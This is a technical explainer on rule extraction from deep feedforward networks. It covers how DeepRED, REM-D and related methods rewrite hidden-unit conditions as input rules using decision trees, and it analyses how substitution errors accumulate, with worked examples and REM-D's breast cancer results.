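# Extracting rules from deep networks layer by layer: how errors compound when hidden units are rewritten in terms of the inputs

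## Hidden units, rules and fidelity

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into IF-THEN rules that a person can read and check. A network makes its prediction through thousands or millions of multiplications, and a doctor cannot tell from them why it classified a patient as high-risk. A rule such as "IF age > 60 AND blood pressure > 150 THEN high risk" gives a reason the doctor can dispute. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 81 methods, dates the first extraction method to 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s, then interest faded, and it returned with deep learning.

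Some of these methods find rules about the intermediate values that the network computes, then rewrite those rules until only the original input features remain. Each rewriting is an approximation, and a deep network may need many of them. The main open questions about this approach are how much the errors add up and whether examining the intermediate values is worth the effort.

### Hidden units and activations

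A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A feedforward network processes the input in one direction through layers of units. The input layer holds the features. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. Common choices are the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second hidden layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on up to the output layer, which usually has one unit per class. The network predicts the class with the largest output.

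A hidden unit is a number that the network computes from the layer below, and its value for a given input x is its activation. For unit j in layer k,

h(k, j)(x) = σ( w₁·h(k−1, 1)(x) + w₂·h(k−1, 2)(x) + … + b ),

where σ is the activation function, the w's and b are the unit's own weights and bias, and layer 0 is the input itself.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error on labelled examples. They are fixed after training, so the activation of any hidden unit, however deep, depends only on the input x. The condition h > 0.5 therefore holds on a definite region of the input space and can in principle be rewritten in terms of the inputs, though the resulting description may be long. Craven and Shavlik point out in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that when all features are discrete, a finite set of rules can describe the network exactly, because there are only finitely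 many possible inputs.

A hidden unit may compute a fixed function, but that function need not be meaningful. Networks are trained to predict well, which doesn't require any unit to represent "high blood pressure" or another concept a person would recognise. They tend to learn what Craven and Shavlik call distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units encodes a meaningful feature and each unit helps encode several. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, argued that unit-by-unit extraction may fail for this reason. El Mekkaoui and colleagues make the same argument about deep networks, where the right intermediate concepts may belong to groups of units, so that a rule about any one unit means little. Because a rule about hidden unit 17 is almost useless to a reader, the rules have to be rewritten in terms of the inputs.

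### Terms, premises and rule sets

A term is a single condition that compares one input or one hidden unit with a threshold, such as income > 40 or h > 0.5. Terms joined by AND make up a premise, which some papers call a clause. A rule attaches a conclusion to a premise, and a rule set is a collection of rules that together assign a class to an input. Suppose a bank sorts loan applicants by income and debt, both in thousands of dollars:

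1. IF debt > 50 THEN refuse
2. IF income > 90 THEN approve
3. IF income > 40 AND debt ≤ 60 THEN approve
4. Otherwise refuse (the default class)

An applicant with an income of 95 and a debt of 55 satisfies the first three premises, which lead to conflicting decisions. Under a first-match policy, the bank applies the first rule whose premise holds, which is rule 1, and refuses. Under a voting policy, every rule whose premise holds gets a vote, sometimes weighted by how reliable the rule was on the training examples. With equal weights, the applicant is approved by two votes to one. The same rules therefore make different classifiers depending on how the bank settles conflicts. Someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 satisfies no premise and is assigned to the default class. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024)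 reviews 132 extraction methods and finds that ordered lists are their most common output.

A rule's premise can refer to hidden units, as in "IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN approve". A set of such rules is an intermediate rule set.

For a small enough unit, the rules follow from the weights by arithmetic. Craven and Shavlik give the example of an output unit with five true-or-false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The unit switches on when the total exceeds zero. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower it, so "IF x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅ THEN y" always holds. Without the condition on x₅, the total can fall to −3, so the shorter rule would be false. Two more rules, with the conditions x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃, and x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₅, cover the remaining cases in which the unit switches on.

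Under these three rules, the unit is on exactly when x₁ is true and at least two of the three conditions x₂, x₃ and NOT x₅ hold. An expression of the form "at least M of these N conditions" is an M-of-N expression, and a rule with such a premise is an M-of-N rule. Ordinary AND is the case M = N, and OR is the case M = 1. The number of conjunctions that one such expression replaces grows quickly with N. For example, "at least 5 of these 10" replaces 252 conjunctions.

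### Decision trees and the rules they contain

Few units in a modern network are small enough for that kind of arithmetic. CRED (2001) and DeepRED (2016), on which most later work builds, instead learn rules from examples by growing decision trees.

A tree-growing algorithm starts with a set of labelled examples at a single node, the root. It tries tests of the form "feature ≤ threshold", picks the one that best separates the labels, uses it to split the examples into two branches, and repeats this at each new node. A node that stops splitting becomes a leaf and predicts the most common label among its examples. Algorithms usually evaluate splits using entropy, which for two labels in proportions p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the examples at a node have the same label.

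Take ten examples, five labelled A and five labelled B, with an entropy of 1. The test x₁ > 0.5 sends four examples to one side, all of them A, and leaves one A and five B on the other. The first group has entropy 0 and the second 0.65, which gives a weighted average of 0.39. The split has gained 0.61. If a second test, x₂ > 3, then isolates the lone A from the five B's, the tree has three leaves, and each path from the root to a leaf becomes one rule:

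- IF x₁ > 0.5 THEN A
- IF x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ > 3 THEN A
- IF x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 3 THEN B

Every input follows exactly one path, so rules that come straight from a tree never conflict and need neither an order nor a vote.

C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993, is the best-known program of this kind. It divides the gain by the entropy of the split to avoid favouring tests that break the data into many small subsets. C5.0, Quinlan's faster successor to C4.5, can also turn a tree into a simplified rule set by dropping terms that contribute little. The premises of the simplified rules may overlap, and C5.0 resolves conflicts by a weighted vote with a default class.

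The minimum split size, μ, is the fewest examples a node must have before it may split. With μ = 2, the tree above grows its second test. With μ = 7, the node with six examples has to become a leaf, the tree shrinks to two rules, and the lone A gets the label B. A larger μ gives a smaller, coarser tree, which is not necessarily worse on new data, because a single odd example may be noise. In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen set a similar minimum as a share of the training examples. Their loosest setting was 2%, which on their largest dataset of 20,000 examples turned any node with fewer than 400 into a leaf. They also capped the depth of each tree at ten and stopped splitting a node once one label made up a set proportion of its examples, between 92% and 99%.

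A tree can learn to predict any yes-or-no fact about the examples, not just their class. For instance, the label can be whether a hidden unit's activation exceeds 0.5.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule set and the network predict the same class. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a prediction matches the true label. One rule set can have lower fidelity than another and still be more accurate. Suppose a two-class network is right on 90 of 100 inputs, and rule set R agrees with it on 88 of those 90 and on 4 of the 10 that the network gets wrong. The fidelity of R is then 92%. With only two classes, R is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong prediction, so it is correct on 88 + 6 = 94 inputs, four more than the network. A second rule set that copied the network on every input would have a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy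 of only 90%. Which rule set is better depends on whether the user wants an accurate classifier or an account of this network.

A rule set can be right where a network is wrong, or wrong where it is right, only on examples where their predictions differ. At 92% fidelity, their accuracies are therefore within 8 percentage points of each other.

Real extractions show the same pattern. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted M-of-N rules from networks that find splice junctions, the boundaries where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a gene's sequence. On the training examples, the rules gave the network's answer 93% of the time. They agreed with the network on 95% of the examples it got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. The overall fidelity of 93% therefore overstates how useful the rules are for finding out where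 a network goes wrong. On new examples, the rules made slightly fewer errors than the networks, though the difference was within statistical noise.

Comprehensibility is harder to measure. Most papers count the rules and the average number of terms per rule, or just the total number of terms. These counts are only proxies, and a rule set can do well on one and badly on another. In another test by Towell and Shavlik, on DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene, an older style of extraction produced 322 rules with 1,582 terms. Each rule is easy to read, with about five terms on average, but few people would read all 322.

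### Opening the network or treating it as a black box

The standard classification of extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Its best-known dimension, translucency, is how much of the network a method uses. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual hidden and output units and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from pairs of inputs and the network's predictions. Eclectic methods use the network's internals but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

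The third class, eclectic, has never been clearly defined. Zilke and colleagues classify Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method as eclectic, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as decompositional. Ciatto and colleagues drop the class and count any method that inspects the internals, even partially, as decompositional. This broader usage is more practical for deep networks because the question is whether the hidden layers help in finding the rules.

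The early decompositional methods worked from the weights of each unit. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced the KT algorithm, which searches for combinations of a unit's inputs that are enough to switch it on or off whatever the other inputs do, much as in the five-input example. A unit with 20 incoming links has about a million subsets of links to consider, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰, so practical versions cap the search and miss rules. Towell and Shavlik reduced the search by grouping links of similar weight, giving every link in a group the group's average weight, discarding groups that could not affect the result, retraining the biases, and writing what was left as M-of-N rules. The running time then grew roughly with the cube of the number of links instead of exponentially. Both approaches assume that every unit is either fully on or fully off,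 which is a tolerable approximation for a steep sigmoid but a poor one for a rectified linear unit, whose activation has no upper limit. The M-of-N method also benefited from being applied to networks that Towell and Shavlik had built out of hand-written biological rules, so each hidden unit began training with a name and its weights began in neat clusters. Hidden units in a deep network that starts from random weights have no such names or clusters.

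Work on rule extraction therefore focused on shallow networks for a long time. When Zilke and colleagues presented DeepRED, they knew of no algorithm that had been explicitly tested on extracting rules from a deep network, and most decompositional algorithms could not handle a second hidden layer. Some later papers have tried to revive the older ideas, but they remain exceptions. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), for example, applies M-of-N extraction one layer at a time. Nearly half of the 132 methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed are pedagogical, and the decompositional remainder includes methods for support vector machines, linear classifiers and ensembles of trees as well as for neural networks. Only 27 of the 132 came with runnable code.

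Only four of the 81 methods in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues are decompositional and built for several hidden layers: DeepRED, REM-D, ECLAIRE and ERENN MHL. CGX and DEXiRE, which are not in the review's tables, bring the number to six. The reviewers judge black-box methods the most suitable for deep networks, because these use only the network's predictions and so do not depend on its architecture or training.

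## How hidden-layer rules are rewritten in terms of the inputs

CRED, DeepRED and REM-D grow decision trees to predict whether a hidden unit's activation exceeds a threshold. The rules from such a tree then replace the corresponding term in an intermediate rule, a step called substitution. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the substitution in DeepRED and REM-D as term-wise, because it replaces each term separately and then combines the results. CRED, on which both are based, also treats each term separately. ECLAIRE, the algorithm proposed in the paper, instead replaces a whole premise at once.

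### One hidden layer: CRED

Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published CRED (Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction) in 2001 for networks with a single hidden layer. The method runs a set of examples through a trained network and records each hidden unit's output for every example.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, a and b. Four rows of the record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

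| x₁ | x₂ | a | b | a > 0.5? | b ≤ 0.6? | Network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.35 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.48 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.74 | yes | no | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | no | yes | 2 |

CRED first grows a tree that predicts the network's class from a and b. It ignores x₁ and x₂ at this stage. Say the tree splits on a at 0.5 and then on b at 0.6, and only one of its leaves predicts class 1. That leaf gives an intermediate rule:

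IF a > 0.5 AND b ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

CRED then grows a further tree for each threshold in the first one. These trees use x₁ and x₂ as features, and their labels are the yes-or-no columns of the table. One tree predicts whether a > 0.5 and another whether b ≤ 0.6. The leaves that predict "yes" supply the substitutes:

- a > 0.5 becomes (x₁ > 0.7) or (x₁ ≤ 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4)
- b ≤ 0.6 becomes (x₂ ≤ 0.4) or (x₁ > 0.3 AND x₂ > 0.4)

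The leaves that predict "no" describe the opposite terms, a ≤ 0.5 and b > 0.6, so a single tree can describe both sides of a threshold.

### Merging the rules

The intermediate rule requires both a > 0.5 and b ≤ 0.6, and each term now has two alternatives. An input satisfies the rule if it meets at least one alternative for each term, so the algorithm writes out all four pairings.

| Alternative for a > 0.5 | Alternative for b ≤ 0.6 | Premise after cleaning |
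|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0.7 | x₂ ≤ 0.4 | x₁ > 0.7 AND x₂ ≤ 0.4 |
| x₁ > 0.7 | x₁ > 0.3 AND x₂ > 0.4 | x₁ > 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4 | x₂ ≤ 0.4 | none: x₂ cannot be both above 0.4 and at most 0.4 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4 | x₁ > 0.3 AND x₂ > 0.4 | x₁ > 0.3 AND x₁ ≤ 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4 |

Cleaning removes two kinds of clutter. It deletes a premise that contradicts itself, because no input can ever satisfy it. Within the premises that survive, it deletes redundant terms. In the second row, for example, any x₁ above 0.7 is also above 0.3, so the term x₁ > 0.3 adds nothing. The final row contained x₂ > 0.4 twice and keeps it once. Three rules for class 1 remain:

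1. IF x₁ > 0.7 AND x₂ ≤ 0.4 THEN class 1
2. IF x₁ > 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4 THEN class 1
3. IF x₁ > 0.3 AND x₁ ≤ 0.7 AND x₂ > 0.4 THEN class 1

No input satisfies more than one of these rules, because the alternatives for each term came from separate paths through a tree. The rules could still be simpler. Rules 1 and 2 differ only in their conditions on x₂, which together cover every value of x₂, so "IF x₁ > 0.7 THEN class 1" could replace both. Cleaning misses this simplification because it checks one premise at a time.

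Merging is ordinary logic and introduces no error of its own, so any discrepancy between the three final rules and the intermediate rule must come from the two trees. If the trees had described a > 0.5 and b ≤ 0.6 perfectly, the final rules would hold for exactly the same inputs as the intermediate rule.

Merging can also shrink the rules. Zilke's master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, which first described DeepRED, gives an example based on Sato and Tsukimoto's trees. The intermediate rule has the premise h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6. The condition h₂ > 0.5 can be replaced by any of three input conditions. One requires i₀ > 0.5, and each of the other two requires i₀ ≤ 0.5 and a particular value of a discrete input, i₁. The condition h₁ ≤ 0.6 can only be replaced by i₀ ≤ 0.4. Combining this with i₀ > 0.5 gives a contradiction. In the other two combinations, i₀ ≤ 0.4 makes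 i₀ ≤ 0.5 redundant, which leaves two short rules that each require i₀ ≤ 0.4 and a particular value of i₁. According to Zilke, CRED also had a step for simplifying the finished rules.

### Several hidden layers: DeepRED

CRED assumes that the layer below the hidden units is the input layer. Zilke and colleagues removed this restriction in DeepRED by adding a round of trees for each extra hidden layer. For a network with k hidden layers, the algorithm handles one class at a time, as follows.

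1. Write a starting rule for the class: IF the class's output unit > 0.5 THEN predict the class.
2. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. Grow a C4.5 tree that predicts, from the activations in hidden layer k, whether the starting rule's term is true. Turn the tree into intermediate rules about layer k.
4. Collect all the terms in those rules and remove duplicates.
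5. For each distinct term, label every training example "true" or "false" according to its recorded activation in layer k. Grow a tree that predicts this label from the recorded activations in layer k − 1, and turn it into rules.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 one layer further down each time, until the trees test the input features.
7. Merge from the top. Substitute the rules about layer k − 1 into the rules about layer k, which gives rules that predict the class from layer k − 1. Delete contradictory rules and then redundant terms. Continue downwards until the rules mention only inputs.

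In the published pseudocode, the layer numbers in lines 8 and 9, which prepare the data for each tree, are one too high. The order used here matches the comments beside those lines and the paper's prose.

The starting rule assigns a class when that class's output exceeds 0.5. With two classes and outputs that add up to 1, this always matches the network's prediction. With three classes, the outputs might be 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The network then predicts the first class, but no output exceeds 0.5, so no starting rule applies. REM-D uses a threshold of 1 divided by the number of classes, which both the first and second classes would pass in this example. Neither threshold reproduces the network's choice of the largest output when there are more than two classes. Zilke and colleagues avoided the problem by testing DeepRED only on two-class tasks.

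A hidden unit can have any number of thresholds, but because DeepRED works from the output down, it only needs trees for those that appear in the rules one layer up. It skips units that do not appear in those rules, so, as Zilke points out, it prunes hidden units without a separate pruning step. Because step 4 removes duplicates, a term that occurs in ten rules needs only one tree. Zilke and colleagues found that the cleaning in step 7 drastically reduced running time and memory use.

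### The example with a second hidden layer

Now put a and b in the second hidden layer, above a first hidden layer with units c and d. DeepRED cannot go straight from a and b to the inputs. Its next trees predict a > 0.5 and b ≤ 0.6 from c and d. If those trees happen to have the same shape and thresholds as before, with c in place of x₁ and d in place of x₂, the merge gives the same three rules, now about hidden units:

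1. IF c > 0.7 AND d ≤ 0.4 THEN class 1
2. IF c > 0.7 AND d > 0.4 THEN class 1
3. IF c > 0.3 AND c ≤ 0.7 AND d > 0.4 THEN class 1

These rules contain five distinct terms: c > 0.7, c > 0.3, c ≤ 0.7, d > 0.4 and d ≤ 0.4. As published, DeepRED grows a tree for each term, this time from x₁ and x₂, then substitutes the resulting rules and cleans up as before. The number of rules can grow quickly during substitution. If every term had two alternatives, the three rules would expand into 4, 4 and 8 combinations before any deletions.

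The task requires fewer than five trees, since c > 0.7 and c ≤ 0.7 are opposites, as are d > 0.4 and d ≤ 0.4. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, use a related method that avoids this repetition by writing one term of each pair as the negation of the other.

They also give an example with real activations. They trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. Only one unit from each layer turned out to be needed, called p and q here:

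| Inputs | p (first hidden layer) | q (second hidden layer) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The top tree assigns class 0 if q ≤ −0.372 and class 1 otherwise. The next tree uses the first hidden layer to predict whether q ≤ −0.372. According to this tree, the condition holds when p ≤ 0.223 or p > 0.746. The bottom trees then rewrite these two ranges in terms of the inputs. The first range corresponds to both inputs being 0, and the second to both being 1.

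Trieu and Son leave the rules chained like this so that a reader can follow a prediction through p and q. DeepRED would merge them into two rules, "IF both inputs are 0 THEN class 0" and "IF both inputs are 1 THEN class 0". Trieu and Son's top tree also learns to predict the labels in the dataset, while DeepRED's learns to predict the network's output, which matches the labels only where the network is right.

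The extraction is perfect here because there are only four possible inputs and every tree was grown on all of them. With numerical features, the training data does not include most of the inputs the rules will be applied to.

### Every tree learns from the network's true activations

The trees in the XOR example used the values of p and q that the network computed. CRED, DeepRED and REM-D also take both the features and the labels of each tree from the network's recorded activations, so no tree learns from the output of another tree.

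In the network with two hidden layers, DeepRED grows the tree for a > 0.5 using the exact activations of c and d on each training example as features. It works from the output down, so it has not yet grown the trees that will replace the conditions c > 0.7 and d > 0.4. It therefore cannot make the tree for a > 0.5 compensate for the errors in those later trees.

The finished rules contain no activations, although the trees they came from were built using real ones. For a new input, tests on x₁ and x₂ decide whether c > 0.7 counts as true. That result, together with similar ones for the other terms, decides whether a > 0.5 counts as true, and so on up to the class. Suppose the real activation of c is 0.75, but the tests on x₁ and x₂ put it at 0.7 or below. The tree for a > 0.5 may then give the wrong answer, even if it makes no errors on real activations, because c > 0.7 has been wrongly marked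 false.

Working from the top layer down establishes which thresholds for c and d the upper layers' rules use before any trees are grown to predict them. An algorithm could in principle work upwards from the inputs and grow each tree on the approximations below it, but it would have to choose those thresholds in advance. The drawback of the top-down order is that each tree is trained on more accurate information than the merged rules will have.

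None of these trees uses the network's weights directly, although the weights determine the activations. In slides on DeepRED, Zilke and colleagues therefore call the algorithm decompositional with respect to neurons but pedagogical with respect to each neuron's behaviour. The algorithm divides the network into units and then treats each unit as a black box.

### What REM-D changes

In their 2021 paper *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues presented REM-D, a version of this approach for medical data. It keeps DeepRED's term-wise substitution and makes two main changes, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues class as implementation optimisations.

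REM-D uses C5.0, whereas DeepRED used C4.5. Shams and colleagues also turned on the winnowing option, which, before growing the tree, discards features that seem unhelpful. This is useful when the first hidden layer has a thousand genes as inputs.

C5.0's rules may overlap, so REM-D resolves conflicts by an unweighted vote in which every satisfied rule counts once. Merging can give a class extra votes because its alternatives overlap. If a premise has two terms, and an input satisfies two overlapping alternatives for one and three for the other, it satisfies six merged rules, and the class gets six votes. Merging preserves whether at least one rule for the class holds, but the prediction also depends on how many hold.

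REM-D also changes when rules are merged. DeepRED extracts and stores the intermediate rules for all layers before it merges any of them. REM-D substitutes each layer's rules as soon as it has them, cleans up the result, and then moves down a layer. This takes less memory, and REM-D grows trees only for terms that remain after the cleanup.

REM-D grows fewer trees than DeepRED when merging removes terms from the rules. In the example from Zilke's thesis, the rules contained three terms about i₀ before merging (i₀ > 0.5, i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₀ ≤ 0.4) and only i₀ ≤ 0.4 afterwards. If i₀ had been a hidden unit, DeepRED would have grown a tree for each of the three terms, and REM-D would have grown one. In the example with c and d, all five terms remain after merging, so REM-D saves no trees.

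Early merging changes which trees the algorithm grows, but REM-D still takes the features and labels at every layer from the network's recorded activations. Its trees are therefore no better able to compensate for errors in the layers below than DeepRED's are.

REM-D's substitution procedure can also eliminate a rule entirely because of a single term. For each term in the rule, the procedure lists the premises of all rules that conclude the term is true, then forms every combination across the lists. If C5.0 has pruned a term's tree so heavily that no rule predicts "true", that term's list is empty. No combinations can be formed, so the rule being rewritten is lost, however well its other terms were described.

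### REM-D's breast cancer results

Shams and colleagues tested REM-D on METABRIC, a public dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. One task was to distinguish the two most common types of tumour, ductal and lobular, by the activity of 1,004 genes. The other was to predict from the activity of 1,000 genes whether a tumour was ER-positive or ER-negative. The networks for both tasks had hidden layers of 128 and 16 units. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four.

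| | Ductal or lobular | ER-positive or ER-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,694 | 1,980 |
| Network's accuracy | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| Rules' accuracy | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Fidelity | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Median number of rules | 137 | 103 |
| Median terms per rule | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Median extraction time | 144 seconds | 101 seconds |

The accuracy and fidelity figures are averages over the five groups. Shams and colleagues tried four values for the minimum number of examples in a tree node and reported the figures for the value that gave the most accurate rules.

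The fidelity of 88.4% on the ductal-lobular task is less impressive than it looks, because about 91% of the patients had ductal tumours. A single rule that always predicted "ductal" would have been more accurate than either the network or the extracted rules. Judging by the network's error rate and the number of lobular cases, that rule would also have agreed with the network on between 80% and 97% of patients, so the extracted rules may have been no more faithful. However, Shams and colleagues gave the classes different weights in training, which usually lowers a network's overall accuracy somewhat but helps it detect more of the rare cases.

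The ER task is a better test. Always predicting "ER-positive" would be right for 76% of patients and could match the network on at most about 80%. REM-D's rules matched the network on 92.6% of patients, but were 3.6 percentage points less accurate than it.

One can also calculate from the published averages how often the rules repeated the network's mistakes. When two classifiers disagree on a two-class task, exactly one of them is right. On the ductal-lobular task, the rules and the network disagreed on 11.6% of patients. Given their accuracies, the rules must have been right on 6.0% and the network on the other 5.6%. The network was wrong on 11.8% of patients, so the rules repeated its mistake on the remaining 5.8%, or about half of its errors. By the same calculation, they repeated 56% of its errors on the ER task. In both tasks the rules matched about 94% of the network's correct predictions.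 Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction rules also matched their network's correct predictions more often than its errors.

Individual rules are short enough to check against medical knowledge. One is "IF CDH1 > 0.4 AND OTUD6B > 0.35 THEN ductal", where the numbers are rescaled levels of gene activity. CDH1 was the most common gene in the ductal-lobular rules. Earlier research had found it to be less active in lobular tumours, and the thresholds fit that finding. Every ductal rule that included CDH1 set a minimum level for it, and close to 80% of the lobular rules that included it set a maximum. The gene's presence is unsurprising because the researchers had added it and three others to the data based on known differences between the two types, but the direction of the thresholds came from the extraction.

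Rule counts, running times and memory use varied widely between the five groups of patients, so Shams and colleagues reported medians. They did not run DeepRED for comparison because of its memory and time demands, so these results cannot separate the effect of C5.0 from that of earlier merging.

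## The error made in a single substitution

DeepRED and REM-D replace a condition such as a > 0.5 with rules learned from the layer below, and those rules rarely match the condition on every input. The one-step error is the share of inputs on which the rules give a different truth value from the condition when applied to the network's true activations. For example, if the tree for a > 0.5 uses the true activations of c and d and is wrong on 30 of 1,000 inputs, its one-step error is 3%. Mistakes in the rules for c and d do not count towards it.

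Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), who introduced CGX in *CGXPLAIN*, say this error arises because "not every hidden layer can be perfectly represented in terms of the input". Strictly speaking, every hidden layer can be, because the inputs determine every activation. But there is usually no short list of threshold rules that picks out exactly the inputs on which a > 0.5. Hemker and colleagues add that substitution always contains an error, which is also slightly too strong, since the trees in the XOR example made none. With numerical features, though, an exact substitute is unusual.

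### A staircase along a diagonal

To see why, suppose a hidden unit computes h = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where σ is the sigmoid. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the condition h > 0.5 holds exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that the possible inputs fill a unit square and the share of inputs in any region equals the region's area. The condition holds above the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right.

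A term such as x₂ > 0.5 cuts the square along a horizontal or vertical line. Premises therefore describe rectangles, which can only follow a diagonal in steps. With one step, the substitute is "x₂ > 0.5". With two, it is:

- IF x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.75 THEN true
- IF x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.25 THEN true

In general, divide the square into n vertical strips of width 1/n. The diagonal falls by 1/n across each strip, and the rule for that strip puts its threshold on x₂ halfway down. The threshold line crosses the diagonal in the middle of the strip and leaves a small triangle of wrong answers on each side. Both short sides of the triangle have length 1/(2n), so its area is 1/(8n²). There are 2n triangles, which gives a one-step error of

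2n × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n).

The error is 25% for one step, 12.5% for two and 6.25% for four. Reaching 1% takes 25 rules, and reaching 0.1% takes 250. Unequal steps reduce the error a little. The single rule "IF x₁ > ⅓ AND x₂ > ⅓ THEN true" is wrong on a sixth of inputs, and the best staircase with n rules is wrong on 1/(4n + 2) of them, so halving the error still takes about twice as many rules.

With three inputs of equal weight, the boundary is a tilted plane. The strips become an n-by-n grid of columns, each with its own threshold on the third input, so halving the error takes about four times as many rules. With d inputs there are nᵈ⁻¹ columns, which for ten inputs means 512 when n = 2 and 262,144 when n = 4. Some columns lie entirely on one side of the boundary and can merge, but the number of rules still grows at this rate as the error shrinks.

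Real units are often easier to approximate than this. If one weight dominates, the boundary runs almost parallel to an axis. For example, if the condition is x₁ + 0.1x₂ > 0.55, the single term x₁ > 0.5 is wrong on 2.5% of inputs. Real data also leaves much of the input space empty, and inputs far from the boundary cause no errors. If x₁ and x₂ always had the same value, x₁ > 0.5 would be a perfect substitute for x₁ + x₂ > 1, but it would hide the unit's use of x₂. Hemker and colleagues warn more generally that when features depend on each other, extracted rules can predict well from variables that the network does not use.

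### Small samples, early stopping and rare conditions

The staircase calculation assumes that the boundary's location is known, but in practice the tree-learning algorithm has to estimate it from training examples. Two thousand examples are enough to locate a boundary well when there are two features. With a thousand genes, as in REM-D's breast cancer networks, a few genes may separate the labels by chance, and the algorithm may split on one of them. The tree's error on the training examples will then be misleadingly low.

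Because the network can label any input, synthetic examples can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. In the doctoral thesis *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, Odense (2019) generated 10,000 synthetic DNA sequences to test rules on a dataset with only 106 real ones. Synthetic inputs have to resemble real ones, or a tree grown on them wastes splits on regions that contain no real inputs.

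Early stopping adds error even when examples are plentiful. To build the staircase, a tree has to split each strip once on x₂, which it can do only if the strip holds at least μ examples. With N examples there can be at most N/μ strips, so the error is at least about μ/(4N). DeepRED's loosest setting, 2% of the examples, allows 50 strips and a minimum error of about 0.5%. That is small, but with ten equally important inputs even the coarsest grid has 512 columns, far more than 50. DeepRED also stops splitting a branch once one label is common enough. At a setting of 92%, this rule lets a tree mislabel up to 8% of its training examples.

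Pruning normally keeps a tree from fitting mislabelled examples, but there are none here because the layer below determines each activation exactly. Pruning can still remove thresholds that fit only the sample, but its main benefit is shorter rules. Hemker and colleagues note that limiting tree depth too much makes these methods perform considerably worse.

Rare conditions cause a different problem. Each threshold in a higher tree is chosen to separate that tree's own labels, and a split near the bottom may involve only 50 examples. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 training examples exceed the threshold of such a split. The next tree down has to predict this condition on all 1,000 examples, although the answer matters only for the few that satisfy the rest of the premise. At its root, 98% of the labels are already "false", so under DeepRED's stopping rule with a setting of, say, 95%, the tree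 would never make its first split.

A tree that always answers "false" has a one-step error of only 2%. A tree that finds 15 of the 20 true cases and wrongly includes 30 others has an error of 3.5%, but it is probably more useful. With the first tree, no input can satisfy the premise, and in REM-D the rule disappears. A low one-step error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the condition holds.

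### M-of-N rules for the layers of a deep network

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez measured one-step error layer by layer, though they didn't call it that. They gave every rule the network's own activations as inputs, so errors from lower layers could not affect the result. They used M-of-N rules instead of trees, and searched for a rule for each hidden unit.

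1. Choose the threshold on the unit's activation that best separates the network's predicted classes, as measured by entropy. This gives the condition to explain.
2. For each input to the unit, choose the threshold that best predicts this condition. Negate the resulting term if the input's weight is negative.
3. Sort the terms by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. Try every M-of-N rule that uses the first N terms, for every N and M, along with "always true" and "always false". Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

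Sorting the terms reduces the number of rules to search from exponential in the number of inputs to roughly the square of that number. Odense proves that searching in this order finds the most accurate M-of-N rule when the inputs are binary and all their combinations are equally likely. When inputs are correlated, the search may miss the best rule.

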